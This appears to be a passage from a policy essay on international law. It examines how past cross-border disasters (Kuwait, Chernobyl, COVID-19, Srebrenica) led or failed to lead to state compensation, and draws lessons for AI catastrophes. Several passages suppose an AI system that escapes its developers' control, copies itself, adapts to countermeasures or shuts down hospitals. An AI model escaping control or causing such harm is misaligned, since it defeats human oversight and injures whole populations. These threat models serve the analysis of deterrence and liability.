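Iraq has probably paid the largest sum that an international claims process has ever collected from one state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for the direct losses and set up a commission to compensate the victims. The president of the commission's governing council told the UN Security Council (2022) that the commission had received 2.7 million claims for $352 billion. Third World Network puts the total awarded at $52,383,356,715. The last instalment went to Kuwait's state oil company in January 2022, more than thirty years after the invasion.

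Iraq had little choice about paying. A coalition led by the United States had just defeated its army, and the Security Council required it to set aside part of its income from oil exports. The compensation came from that income, according to UN Geneva's *Closure of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (2022). TRT World's *UN ends Iraq's requirement to pay victims of Kuwait invasion* puts the share at 5% in 2013, when the Council gave up the option of using force to back several of its demands, and at 3% by the end. The United Nations Compensation Commission (2022) credited Iraq with meeting its obligations despite extraordinary security and economic difficulties, so the later payments were partly willing.

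Nobody could collect from the leading AI powers in this way. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and neither is likely to lose a war and have its exports taxed to compensate foreign victims. Even the certainty of paying as much as Iraq did would not have justified the $2 billion delay in the earlier example.

The International Court of Justice awards smaller sums. In February 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, in five annual instalments, for deaths, looting and destruction in a war that began in 1998. Part of the award was for Uganda's failure to restrain armed groups in a district it occupied.

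| Claim | Amount sought | Amount awarded or agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail, damage after 1931 | $2.1m | $78,000 | 4% |
| *Cosmos 954* | C$6.0m | C$3.0m | 50% |
| Invasion of Kuwait | $352bn | $52.4bn | 15% |
| Uganda's war in the Congo | more than $11bn | $325m | 3% |

The low percentages don't prove that victims were undercompensated, because claimants exaggerate and some losses can't be documented. *Cosmos 954* is the fairest test because Canada knew what it had spent, and Canada still bore most of the cost.

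The part of the Congo's claim that the Court rejected is more worrying for AI. About half of the claim was for damage to the country's economy as a whole, and the Court found no sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that damage and Uganda's conduct. The Trail arbitrators had rejected local shopkeepers' claims for much the same reason. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid for three weeks, the damage to the country's economy might be the largest loss and also the one a court would be least likely to make another state pay for.

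### Whether compensation may ruin a state

The traditional standard of compensation comes from the *Factory at Chorzów* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1928. Paparinskis (2024) explains in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* that the responsible state must pay the value of restoring things to how they were, plus any loss that restoration would not cover. The state's ability to pay does not affect the amount.

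The worry that reparation could ruin a country is old. In 1996 the International Law Commission drafted a clause under which reparation could never deprive a population of its means of subsistence, but the final articles of 2001 omit it. In its commentary, the Commission acknowledged the fear of "crippling requirements" and replied that compensation is limited to the damage actually suffered. That limit prevents the victim from profiting, but it does not protect a poor country that has caused enormous damage.

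Mārtiņš Paparinskis, a Latvian international lawyer, argued in 2020 that the law should not demand full compensation when paying it would cripple the responsible state or its people. His argument is strongest for the people, who may have had no say in what their government did. The obvious objection is that the victims bear whatever loss the responsible state doesn't compensate. The International Court of Justice avoided the question in Uganda's case by finding that Uganda could afford the award.

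Paparinskis can now influence the rules, because the International Law Commission took up compensation in 2025 and made him Special Rapporteur (*Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, 2025). His first report (A/CN.4/793, dated 10 March 2026) proposes that the work include a safeguard against crippling compensation. Oyarzábal supported this in the July debate and also raised the problem of interest, which can outgrow the original debt. In one case, arbitrators awarded about $16 million for an investor's property that had been worth $4.15 million when Costa Rica took it 22 years earlier.

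A safeguard would weaken deterrence, as any cap on liability does, but it could also strengthen it, because a government may be more willing to accept a court's jurisdiction and pay what the court orders if it knows the bill can't ruin it. For example, a $500 billion debt with a 5% chance of payment has an expected value of $25 billion, while a $60 billion debt with a 50% chance has an expected value of $30 billion. Nobody knows whether a cap would raise the odds of payment that much.

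Oyarzábal also pointed out that large awards can discourage regulation. Many treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from a government whose measures damage their business, and fear of losing such a case may stop the government from acting. If a government ordered an AI company to halt a training run, the company's foreign shareholders might bring a claim. The prospect of paying them would make the government less willing to order the halt, and it would be more immediate than the prospect of paying the victims of a catastrophe.

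### A compensation system for AI

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that work on AI risk has concentrated on prevention and neglected what happens to victims afterwards. Tran reviews how other fields compensate people across borders and suggests what a compensation system for AI harms might borrow from them, mainly strict liability, a common fund, risk-sharing between states, and "channelling", which means directing every claim to one designated party. Tran deliberately does not design an institution.

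The most developed model is the liability system for nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention, which dates from 1960, a reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault, so victims know whom to claim from. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. The total is at least €1.5 billion, about a thirtieth of what Iraq paid.

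Tran acknowledges several difficulties. A reactor has one operator, whereas one company may train an AI model, a second adapt it and a third deploy it. The company closest to the accident could be a start-up with no money. Public backing could also leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies keep the profits. Such a system also needs the countries where the danger is to join. China remains outside both of the main nuclear liability regimes, and its rivalry with the United States makes an AI agreement harder.

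Such a system could do the most good after a smaller survivable catastrophe with many victims and modest individual losses. Tran gives the example of no-fault schemes for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which offered compensation even in countries whose courts barely function. In the largest survivable catastrophes, a fund could pay for only a fraction of the damage.

It would do much worse against an uncontainable catastrophe. Insurance depends on most members being unharmed when a few make a claim, but a system spreading through computers everywhere would harm the contributors too, and an extinction-level catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate. The nuclear treaties also set deadlines for claims, generally ten years for property damage and, in many countries, thirty for personal injury. People harmed later by a system that nobody could remove would miss them.

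A fund could still affect behaviour beforehand if it charged riskier companies or countries more. They would pay the premium every year, whether or not anything went wrong, so it would not come too late, as reparation would. But an insurer sets its premiums by the claims it expects to pay, and it would never have to pay a claim for extinction. The member states would have to deliberately add a charge for that risk, and they would first have to agree on how likely it is.

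## Disasters without claims between states: Chernobyl and COVID-19

The claims over the smelter and the satellite were small, and each had a single injured state. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the COVID-19 pandemic did damage in many countries, some of it permanent. Several governments had the lawyers and arguably the legal grounds to take the Soviet Union or China to an international court over these disasters, but none did, and governments wrote treaties afterwards instead.

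### The accident and the delay in warning

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two and a half days. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, a collection of Soviet documents, the first signal to reach other countries was contamination in Sweden. On the morning of 28 April a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. Moscow admitted to an accident that evening, in a statement a few sentences long. By then it had emptied the nearest town, and it went on to evacuate more than 116,000 people while obscuring what had happened, as Bellona's *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence* (2026) recalls. (Bellona is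 an environmental group.)

The delay mattered because some of the harm was avoidable. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, especially in children, but ordinary iodine protects well if people take it early enough. Poland relied on its own measurements and began handing out iodine on 29 April, eventually to more than ten million children. A warning on the first day would have let Poland start before the cloud arrived.

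UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine later estimated that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe had received significant amounts of caesium-137, which takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. Over 70% of that area was in those three countries, all then part of the Soviet Union. The rest, up to about 60,000 square kilometres, was abroad.

Foreign losses fell mostly on farmers. The European Community stopped importing fresh food from much of Eastern Europe for several weeks. Sweden condemned most of the reindeer meat that its Sami herders produced in the first year. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from about 9,800 farms with more than four million animals, and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

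The Soviet Union's own losses were far larger. Belarus alone has put its losses at $235 billion over thirty years. In the worked example, L stood for the loss a government expects its own country to suffer. Here L was enormous, but it did not make the Soviet government careful enough. Malone points out in *The Chernobyl Accident* that many engineers thought this type of reactor outdated and that countries outside the Soviet Union had largely abandoned it. Tests at a similar plant in 1983 had also shown that inserting the control rods, which are supposed to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers told the other plants but did not correct the flaw, and it contributed to the explosion.

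The Soviet government had strong selfish reasons to prevent a disaster at Chernobyl, but it misjudged the danger. The prospect of compensation claims from other states would probably not have helped much, because officials who thought an explosion practically impossible would have seen almost no chance of having to pay.

### Why nobody claimed

West Germany publicly raised the question of compensation. Britain formally reserved the right to claim, and Sweden considered a claim but decided against it. Soviet officials replied that other governments had overreacted and caused many of the losses themselves. None of the three governments pursued a claim.

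In May 1986, several lawyers told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*) that there was little chance of recovering compensation from the Soviet Union, because Chernobyl differed in crucial ways from the Corfu Channel, Trail Smelter and *Cosmos 954* cases. They thought Moscow might still pay to improve its image, but it never did.

Canada had accepted responsibility for the Trail smelter by treaty, and the Soviet Union had done the same for damage caused by its satellites. But at the time of Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had joined neither of the treaties on nuclear liability, and those treaties direct claims to the plant's operator rather than the state. It had not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction either, so a claimant would also have had to find a court that could hear the case. The claim would have rested on the customary duty to prevent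 cross-border harm, and in 1986 lawyers disagreed about whether a claimant had to prove carelessness.

The failure to warn was the strongest part of the case, because Albania had lost *Corfu Channel* on similar grounds. But a claimant could have recovered only the losses that a prompt warning would have prevented. A warning from Moscow on 26 April could have got iodine to Polish children sooner, but a Welsh farmer's sheep would still have eaten contaminated grass.

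Britain, West Germany and Sweden, the likely claimants, also ran several reactors each, so any rule that made the Soviet Union pay for fallout would have made them pay for fallout from their own accidents. Britain had already had a serious accident at Windscale in 1957, when a reactor fire spread radioactive iodine as far as the European mainland.

Other states also had diplomatic reasons not to bring claims. Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for a year and seemed willing to negotiate over nuclear weapons. Western engineers also badly wanted to know what had gone wrong, and Soviet scientists told them in a surprisingly frank presentation in Vienna in August 1986. The Soviet government would have had good reason to disclose less if it had been defending itself against a claim for billions.

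Some of this was specific to the Cold War, but claims would be difficult even between friendly states. Suttenberg (2016) imagines Germany claiming cleanup costs for contamination against France, a friendly neighbour with the same commitment to courts. He thinks Germany should win, but only after years of complicated proceedings, and notes that Germany could instead bear the remaining costs itself.

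### The nuclear treaties

On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions drafted in about four weeks that summer. The first requires a country to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of a nuclear accident whose radiation could threaten their safety, and to tell them when and where it happened. The second sets out how countries request and provide emergency help. The Soviet Union signed both on the first day. Neither convention makes the country where an accident happens liable for the damage.

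Governments took another eight years to agree on a treaty about preventing accidents, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to report every three years on the safety of its own plants. In a process of peer review, the other members read the report, send written questions and discuss it at a closed meeting, but nobody can fine a country that does badly.

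If a member can't make a plant safe, it must plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs when deciding the date. Ukraine ran Chernobyl's last reactor until December 2000 and closed the plant under a separate agreement with the G7 countries and the European Union, which had promised to help pay for the consequences. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a tougher rule on upgrading old reactors. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

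The duty to notify has weaknesses too. In the autumn of 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia never acknowledged a release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to hurt anyone, so Russia may not have broken the 1986 convention. Other countries knew something had happened only because they had detectors, as Sweden had in 1986. A government that kept quiet about an escaped AI system would be harder to catch, because software does not release radioactive material that other countries can measure.

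The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* credits the accident with major changes in safety culture and in cooperation between East and West. The association represents the nuclear industry, which has an interest in reporting such changes. It also considers the reactor's design so unusual that the accident has little relevance to most other plants. The cooperation was real, but it is hard to separate the treaties' effect on safety from the effects of Western money and engineers' fear of another accident.

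Bellona is much more critical of the IAEA. It complains that when armies attack nuclear plants, the agency's governing body, which includes Russia and the United States, lets the agency do little more than express horror. War is an unusually hard test, but it is generally hard for an agency to restrain the governments that supervise it.

### COVID-19 and the duty to report

A duty to warn other countries about dangerous outbreaks also came out of a disaster, well before COVID-19. A related disease, SARS, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and China was slow to report it. In 2005 governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO). A country must now assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours, notify the WHO within another 24 if it may be an international emergency, and keep sharing what it learns.

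Critics accuse China of breaking those rules in the winter of 2019–20. By late December doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and the police soon reprimanded some of the doctors for spreading rumours. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked for details the next day and received them on 3 January. A scientist published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, more than a week after Chinese laboratories had sequenced it. Officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. China maintains that it reported promptly and openly.

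No court has decided who is right. An independent panel set up at the request of WHO members found in 2021 that the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020, and criticised the WHO for being slow, but it was not asked to decide whether China had broken the law. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. The answer affects which duty China might have breached, since a laboratory leak would raise questions about safety as well as reporting.

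Several public demands for compensation from China over COVID-19 named huge sums, but none was a formal invocation of state responsibility. In April 2020 a British think tank, the Henry Jackson Society, said Britain might claim £351 billion. The German newspaper *Bild* published an invoice for €149 billion. In 2021 Donald Trump, then out of office, called for China to pay $10 trillion.

The actual damage was of the same order as the largest of those figures. The WHO estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. The International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, nearly as much as China's whole economy produced in 2020. Full compensation would have ruined China, and no one could have forced it to pay.

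A claimant would also have needed a court that could hear the case. China does not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and the Health Regulations provide for arbitration only between countries that agree to it. Some lawyers suggested using a clause in the WHO's constitution that sends disputes about the constitution to the ICJ. No country tried this, and the Court might well have ruled that a dispute about reporting deadlines belonged under the Regulations.

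Causation would have been at least as difficult to prove. The claimant would have had to show how much illness two or three extra weeks of warning would have prevented. China would certainly have pointed out that many governments did little in February 2020, after the WHO had declared an emergency.

A claim against China also risked retaliation. In April 2020 Australia asked for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins, a much milder step than a claim. The following month China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and it later restricted other Australian exports. China gave commercial reasons, but other governments could see the measures as retaliation. Those governments were also trying to buy masks from Chinese factories at the time, so they had another reason to avoid a dispute.

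### Missouri's judgment against China

The best-known claim came from the US state of Missouri, which can't bring a claim under international law in its own right. In April 2020 its attorney general sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies in a US federal court.

Courts in one country generally can't try another country's government for its governmental acts, a rule called sovereign immunity. The American version, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, makes an exception for commercial activity. A judge dismissed Missouri's case against China in 2022. In 2024 an appeals court revived one part, the allegation that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because it regarded the hoarding as commercial. Missouri's other main claims, including those about how China handled the outbreak, remained barred.

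China did not appear, so the court entered a default judgment in March 2025. It accepted that Missouri would lose $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051 and had overpaid for equipment by $123 million, according to Tibetan Review's *US state moves to enforce $24 billion Covid judgment against China* (2025). The court then tripled the total to about $24.5 billion under American competition law. The debt accrues interest at 3.91%, as the Associated Press' *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion in COVID damages* (2025) reports, so it grows by nearly $1 billion a year.

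The judge also wrote that China seemed to have known about the virus and its spread between people by September 2019. The statement is weak evidence, because nobody was in court to contest it and most genetic studies put the first human infections later.

Missouri has a judgment but probably nothing to collect. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that immunity from having property seized is separate from immunity from being sued. Missouri can take only property that the defendants own and, for China and its ministries, only property they used for the commercial activity in dispute. It would have to find Chinese government assets in America that had been used to hoard masks. Treasury bonds, farmland and shares in American companies don't qualify.

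In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants through diplomatic channels. In August 2026 the government of Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hired an American law firm and asked the court to cancel the judgment. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reports in *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) that they argued the court had no jurisdiction and the judgment interfered with foreign policy. Missouri replied that their request came too late. The judgment was still in dispute in early November.

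The city of Wuhan, its Institute of Virology and the Academy responded by suing Missouri for defamation in a Chinese court in April 2025, less than two months after the judgment. They want an apology and 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). The case has begun in Wuhan, and each side may end up with an enormous judgment that it can't enforce against the other.

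A second American state, Mississippi, won a default judgment of more than $25 billion against China in November 2025. Most of that is a $1,000 penalty for each of about 20.8 million masks, gloves and other items that China allegedly hoarded. The penalty for each death was $500. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, American law doesn't allow such penalties against a foreign government. The judge also ordered China not to conceal the essential facts of a future health crisis that might affect American supplies. The order is close to the assurance of non-repetition that an injured country could demand under international law, but the court has no practical way to enforce it.

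These cases had some effect, since Chinese bodies that had ignored Missouri's case for six years eventually hired lawyers. Mondaq's *从美国密苏里州诉中国案看国家财产执行豁免与中企风险防范*, an article advising Chinese companies, concludes that the judgment matters far more as a threat than as something Missouri can enforce. It advises the companies to keep records showing that they are independent of the state, which does nothing to make anyone report an outbreak sooner.

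A country harmed by a foreign AI system would face the same obstacle if it used its own courts to sue the government that had failed to control the developer. Licensing and inspecting AI companies are governmental acts, so state immunity would probably protect a government that had neglected them. National courts are much more useful against a private company, which has no such immunity and may own offices and data centres abroad that a court can seize.

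### The pandemic treaties

Governments amended the Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The amendments let the WHO's director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alarm. They also create a committee that can advise countries on how to comply but can't punish them. The basic deadlines for reporting an outbreak stayed the same. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

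The WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It deals with preventing and detecting outbreaks and sharing vaccines, but no country can sign it until governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products made from them. Developing countries fear they will hand over samples and genetic data and then be unable to get the vaccines. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic data, which would make it hard to hold anyone to a promise to share.

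Negotiators now hope to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the outbreak, and the agreement would then need sixty ratifications to take effect.

The nuclear notification treaty took five months. It required governments to share only warnings, which are easy to give and have no market value, whereas the pandemic annex divides up something worth a great deal of money. A treaty requiring governments to report serious AI accidents would be closer to the nuclear one. Negotiations over access to the most powerful models would probably go more like those over the pandemic annex.

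### Did responsibility fail?

This history can be read as a failure of state responsibility. Two of the worst disasters of the past fifty years crossed borders, and in each there was at least a serious argument that a government had broken its obligations, but neither government paid other countries compensation. A government deciding today whether to restrain an AI company could reasonably conclude that if the company caused a catastrophe, other countries would complain, reserve their rights and do nothing more. In the worked example, q would then be close to zero.

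The usual reply is that the rules adopted after these disasters matter more than reparation, because they apply before anyone gets hurt. Chernobyl led to duties to warn other countries and to submit reactors to review, and COVID-19 led to stronger health rules.

The reply is correct, but it needs two qualifications. First, writing a duty down doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. Governments adopted the preventive duties in the 2005 International Health Regulations with SARS still fresh in memory, yet if the accusations against China are true, those rules failed in the first weeks of COVID-19, a far larger disaster. Second, the nuclear treaties have a better record, but in forty years they have not faced another accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

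The other qualification is that the states that wrote these treaties had all survived the disasters. The Soviet Union lost a reactor and a large area of farmland, but it could still send a delegation to Vienna in the summer of 1986. COVID-19 killed millions of people but caused no state to collapse. The new duties came too late to help the victims of the disasters that prompted them, so they could be useful only in a later disaster.

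Suppose an AI system built in the United States or China caused a survivable catastrophe by shutting down hospitals in thirty other countries for a month. Most of the thirty governments would probably not bring claims against the country where it was built, particularly if they depended on the same companies or had AI industries of their own. But they would have a strong incentive to agree on rules for reporting and testing, and Chernobyl suggests they could agree on some within months.

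After an uncontainable AI catastrophe, governments could still write treaties, but too late to stop the system that had escaped. COVID-19 is a partial comparison, because the virus is still circulating and no legal remedy can recall it. However, vaccines and immunity made the virus much less deadly, whereas an AI system that adapted to countermeasures might become harder to live with. New rules could still stop a second system from escaping, which would be valuable but a poor substitute for stopping the first.

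An extinction-level catastrophe would leave nobody to claim reparation or learn from what happened. The hopeful reading therefore fails as completely as reparation does, because it depends on states meeting afterwards to agree on rules. Governments would have to write the rules beforehand, either because they believed a forecast or because a smaller accident had frightened them. They can't count on a smaller accident coming first. Weil concedes this problem in his plan to charge companies for near misses, since a dangerous AI system might give no warning before it failed. Even a warning may not be enough, since the COVID-19 pandemic came seventeen years after SARS.

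## When a duty to prevent is breached: Bosnia v. Serbia and the 2025 climate opinion

A duty to prevent catastrophe binds a government beforehand, but other states can demand very little until the government breaches it. The duty is therefore less useful if it can't be breached until the catastrophe happens. The International Court of Justice has given two answers about when a breach occurs. In Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), it held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide is committed. In later environmental cases, it treated carelessness alone as a breach of at least some duties.

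### Serbia and the Srebrenica genocide

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured the town of Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had close political, military and financial links with that army. Bosnia had brought a case in 1993 under the Genocide Convention, a 1948 treaty that obliges its members to prevent and punish genocide. The International Court of Justice (2007) decided that Serbia had neither committed genocide nor been complicit in it, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide.

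The Court said that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, and that how much it can do depends on its influence over the people likely to commit the crime (para. 430). Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. Its leaders may not have known about the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, but they knew how much hatred there was in the region. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and told President Slobodan Milošević of his concern. The Court found that the government had done nothing to prevent the killings.

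No state, Serbia included, can excuse its inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. By the same reasoning, a government that licensed a dangerous AI system could not defend itself by arguing that a foreign rival would have built one anyway.

The judgment supports the defenders up to this point, but in paragraph 431 the Court added that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The duty to act arises earlier, when the state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. The breach begins only when somebody starts to commit genocide or a related crime that the Convention prohibits. If nobody does, a state that could have acted and didn't "cannot be held responsible a posteriori" (after the fact).

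The Court said in paragraph 429 that it was not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. But two paragraphs later it relied on what it called "a general rule of the law of State responsibility", so sceptics can reasonably apply its reasoning to other dangers.

### Where the rule came from

The general rule, in Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, was that the breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event does.

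The idea goes back to Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who led the Commission's work on state responsibility in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978 he proposed, and the Commission provisionally adopted, draft article 23, under which a state breached an obligation to prevent an event only if the event happened. Ago thought a breach required both the event and a lack of care that had allowed it. On his approach, a government that guarded a foreign embassy badly would not breach its duty to protect the building unless someone attacked it.

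James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who finished the project, thought Ago had classified obligations too elaborately. The Commission dropped draft article 23 along with much of the classification. It kept a provision about timing, which became Article 14(3), but without Ago's words "only if".

This history weakens paragraph 431. Article 14 as a whole is about how long a breach lasts, and the Commission's commentary describes duties of prevention as usually requiring best efforts. If a state owes only its best efforts, it is odd that it cannot be in breach until the event occurs, since those efforts might not have prevented it. The Court did little to explain how the duty could be one of effort, as paragraph 430 says, when under paragraph 431 its breach depends on whether the event occurs.

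The rule is still defensible, at least for genocide. Under the Convention, every member that can do anything to restrain the people involved must act. If ignoring a risk were a breach in itself, dozens of states might be in breach whenever a massacre seemed likely, and a court would have to decide how serious the danger had been even when no massacre followed. These objections are much weaker when a government licenses an AI system, because it is usually clear which government issued the licence and whether it asked for an assessment first.

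### What the rule means for extinction

Under paragraph 431, a government that recklessly lets a company build a lethal AI system does not breach any duty of prevention until the system starts to kill, so other states have no breach to complain of before then. If the system kills everyone quickly, those states will have almost no time to bring a claim before they are destroyed. A slower catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that spread for months, would leave governments time to complain, but perhaps not enough time to stop it.

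In the worked example, the government took a 3% risk by letting the training run go ahead without outside tests. If the risk was of extinction, then 97 times out of 100 the government would have committed no breach, and the other three times nobody would be left to accuse it. It could therefore ignore the duty completely without ever having to answer for it.

The rule is less of a problem in an uncontainable catastrophe, because states survive to complain and the breach continues for as long as the event does. When the breach begins depends on what counts as the event. Suppose governments agreed by treaty to prevent AI systems from copying themselves beyond their developers' control. The first such copy would then put a careless government in breach, perhaps long before the system hurt anybody. Treaty drafters can therefore avoid part of the problem by choosing an early event, but only if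 there is some sign of danger before the system causes the worst harm.

### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Fourteen years after Bosnia brought the case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation. Compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the harm (para. 462), and the Court could not tell whether the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia had ways to influence the Bosnian Serbs, but nobody had shown that they would have been enough. The Court's remedy was therefore a declaration that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention (para. 463). It also refused to order guarantees that Serbia would not do so again.

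The same legal test would be a serious obstacle after a survivable AI catastrophe. In the worked example, six months of outside testing would have cut the risk from 3% to 2%. If the government skipped the testing and a catastrophe followed, there would be only a one-in-three chance that testing would have prevented it, so an injured state could hardly prove causation with sufficient certainty. It might recover nothing even if the court had jurisdiction and the careless government could easily pay.

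If testing would have cut the risk to 0.3%, the chance would be nine in ten and the claim would be much stronger. The test therefore deters governments from neglecting precautions that almost always work, but does little to deter them from neglecting precautions that only make a catastrophe less likely. Most precautions now available for advanced AI are probably of the weaker kind.

The Court has since been more flexible. When it ordered Uganda to compensate the Congo in 2022, it required Uganda to show which injuries in the district it had occupied did not result from its failure to keep order there. But an occupying army has far more control over a district than Serbia had over Srebrenica. A government's control over an AI company falls somewhere in between, because the government doesn't command the company's staff but can stop a release by refusing a licence.

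### A road beside the San Juan River

In a dispute over a road, the Court found a breach without finding significant harm. Around the end of 2010, Costa Rica began building Route 1856 along the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. The road is nearly 160 kilometres long and follows the river for 108 of them, in places only five metres from the bank. Nicaragua accused Costa Rica of carelessness and complained that soil washing off the road would damage the river. Costa Rica had already brought a case against Nicaragua over troops and dredging in the same border area, so the Court decided the two cases together.

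The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* sets out the reasoning. Before a state starts an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, due diligence requires it to find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment, a study of the activity's likely effects (para. 153). If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to decide on precautions (para. 168).

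Costa Rica's lawyers said that the government had made a preliminary assessment, but they produced no evidence of one. They also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan forces had occupied land nearby. The Court rejected this argument because the road would take years to build and Costa Rica had declared the emergency only after work began. Costa Rica's later studies did not satisfy the duty either, because they measured the environmental effects the road had already had and did not evaluate future harm (para. 161). The Court held that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the project.

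A government rushing to build advanced AI might make similar excuses. It could call competition with a rival country an emergency, or point to tests that a company ran after releasing its system. The Court left open whether an emergency could ever excuse a missing assessment, but it examined the evidence itself rather than accepting the government's claim, and it gave no credit for studies done after the fact.

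Nicaragua won its claim about the missing assessment but, according to the International Water Law Project's *International Court of Justice*, a summary of the litigation, failed to prove that the road caused significant harm. Costa Rica had therefore breached a procedural duty but not, in the words of a press release from the International Court of Justice (2015), its "substantive environmental obligations". Nicaragua received only a declaration. The Court refused to order Costa Rica to stop because the missing assessment was no longer affecting Nicaragua's rights, and it refused compensation because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

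The judgment therefore partly supports both sides. A state can breach the duty to assess a risk by omission alone. But for the wider duty to avoid significant harm, the judges looked for actual harm, both in the road case and in Costa Rica's complaint about dredging. A sceptic could say they left Ago's rule in place for prevention itself and merely enforced a separate procedural duty. Judge Joan Donoghue went further in a separate opinion. She thought that carelessness at the planning stage could make a state responsible even if no material damage followed.

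For AI, the narrower duty might be enough to start with, because a state worried about a foreign system would first want to know whether anyone had tested it.

### What the Court said about climate change

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions and what follows if they don't. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. Advisory opinions like this one are not binding, but governments and courts take them seriously as statements of binding law. The Court's answers on responsibility, in paragraphs 405 to 455, concern the environment, so lawyers can apply them to AI only by analogy.

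In paragraph 409 of the climate opinion, the Court repeated much of what it had said in *Bosnia v. Serbia* about the effort states must make, but left out the requirement that the harm actually happen. In paragraph 433 it said that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Its examples of wrongful acts in paragraph 444 include failing to regulate emissions or carry out environmental impact assessments.

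Granting a licence can also be part of the breach. The Court mentioned licences for fossil fuel exploration in paragraph 427 and the failure to regulate private companies in paragraph 428.

These paragraphs can be reconciled with paragraph 431 of the 2007 judgment, which they seem to contradict. Damage may be unnecessary in general, even if a state breaches certain duties only when a particular event occurs. The General Assembly had also asked about states that had already caused significant harm, so the Court did not have to decide the case of a government that was careless but caused no such harm. In paragraph 423, it left the timing of particular breaches to future cases.

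Even so, the more natural reading is that a state now commits a breach by being careless about the environment, even if no harm results. In paragraph 445 the Court said that the obligations to end a breach and not repeat it apply "irrespective of the existence of harm". That statement would have little effect on the duty of prevention if a state could breach that duty only by causing harm.

The Court was more cautious about reparation. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove which state's emissions caused which damage, and others' argument that courts should presume the connection (paras. 434–435). It kept the test it had applied to Serbia and called it "flexible enough" for climate change (para. 436). A claimant must show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, which scientists can often establish, and then how far a particular state is to blame for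 the damage (para. 437). The link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but the Court did not think it impossible to prove (para. 438).

After an AI disaster, a claimant might similarly use computer records to show that a particular system caused the harm. It would then have to connect the harm to the government's carelessness, where it would face the one-in-three problem again. The Court did not explain how to treat a precaution that would only have made the harm less likely.

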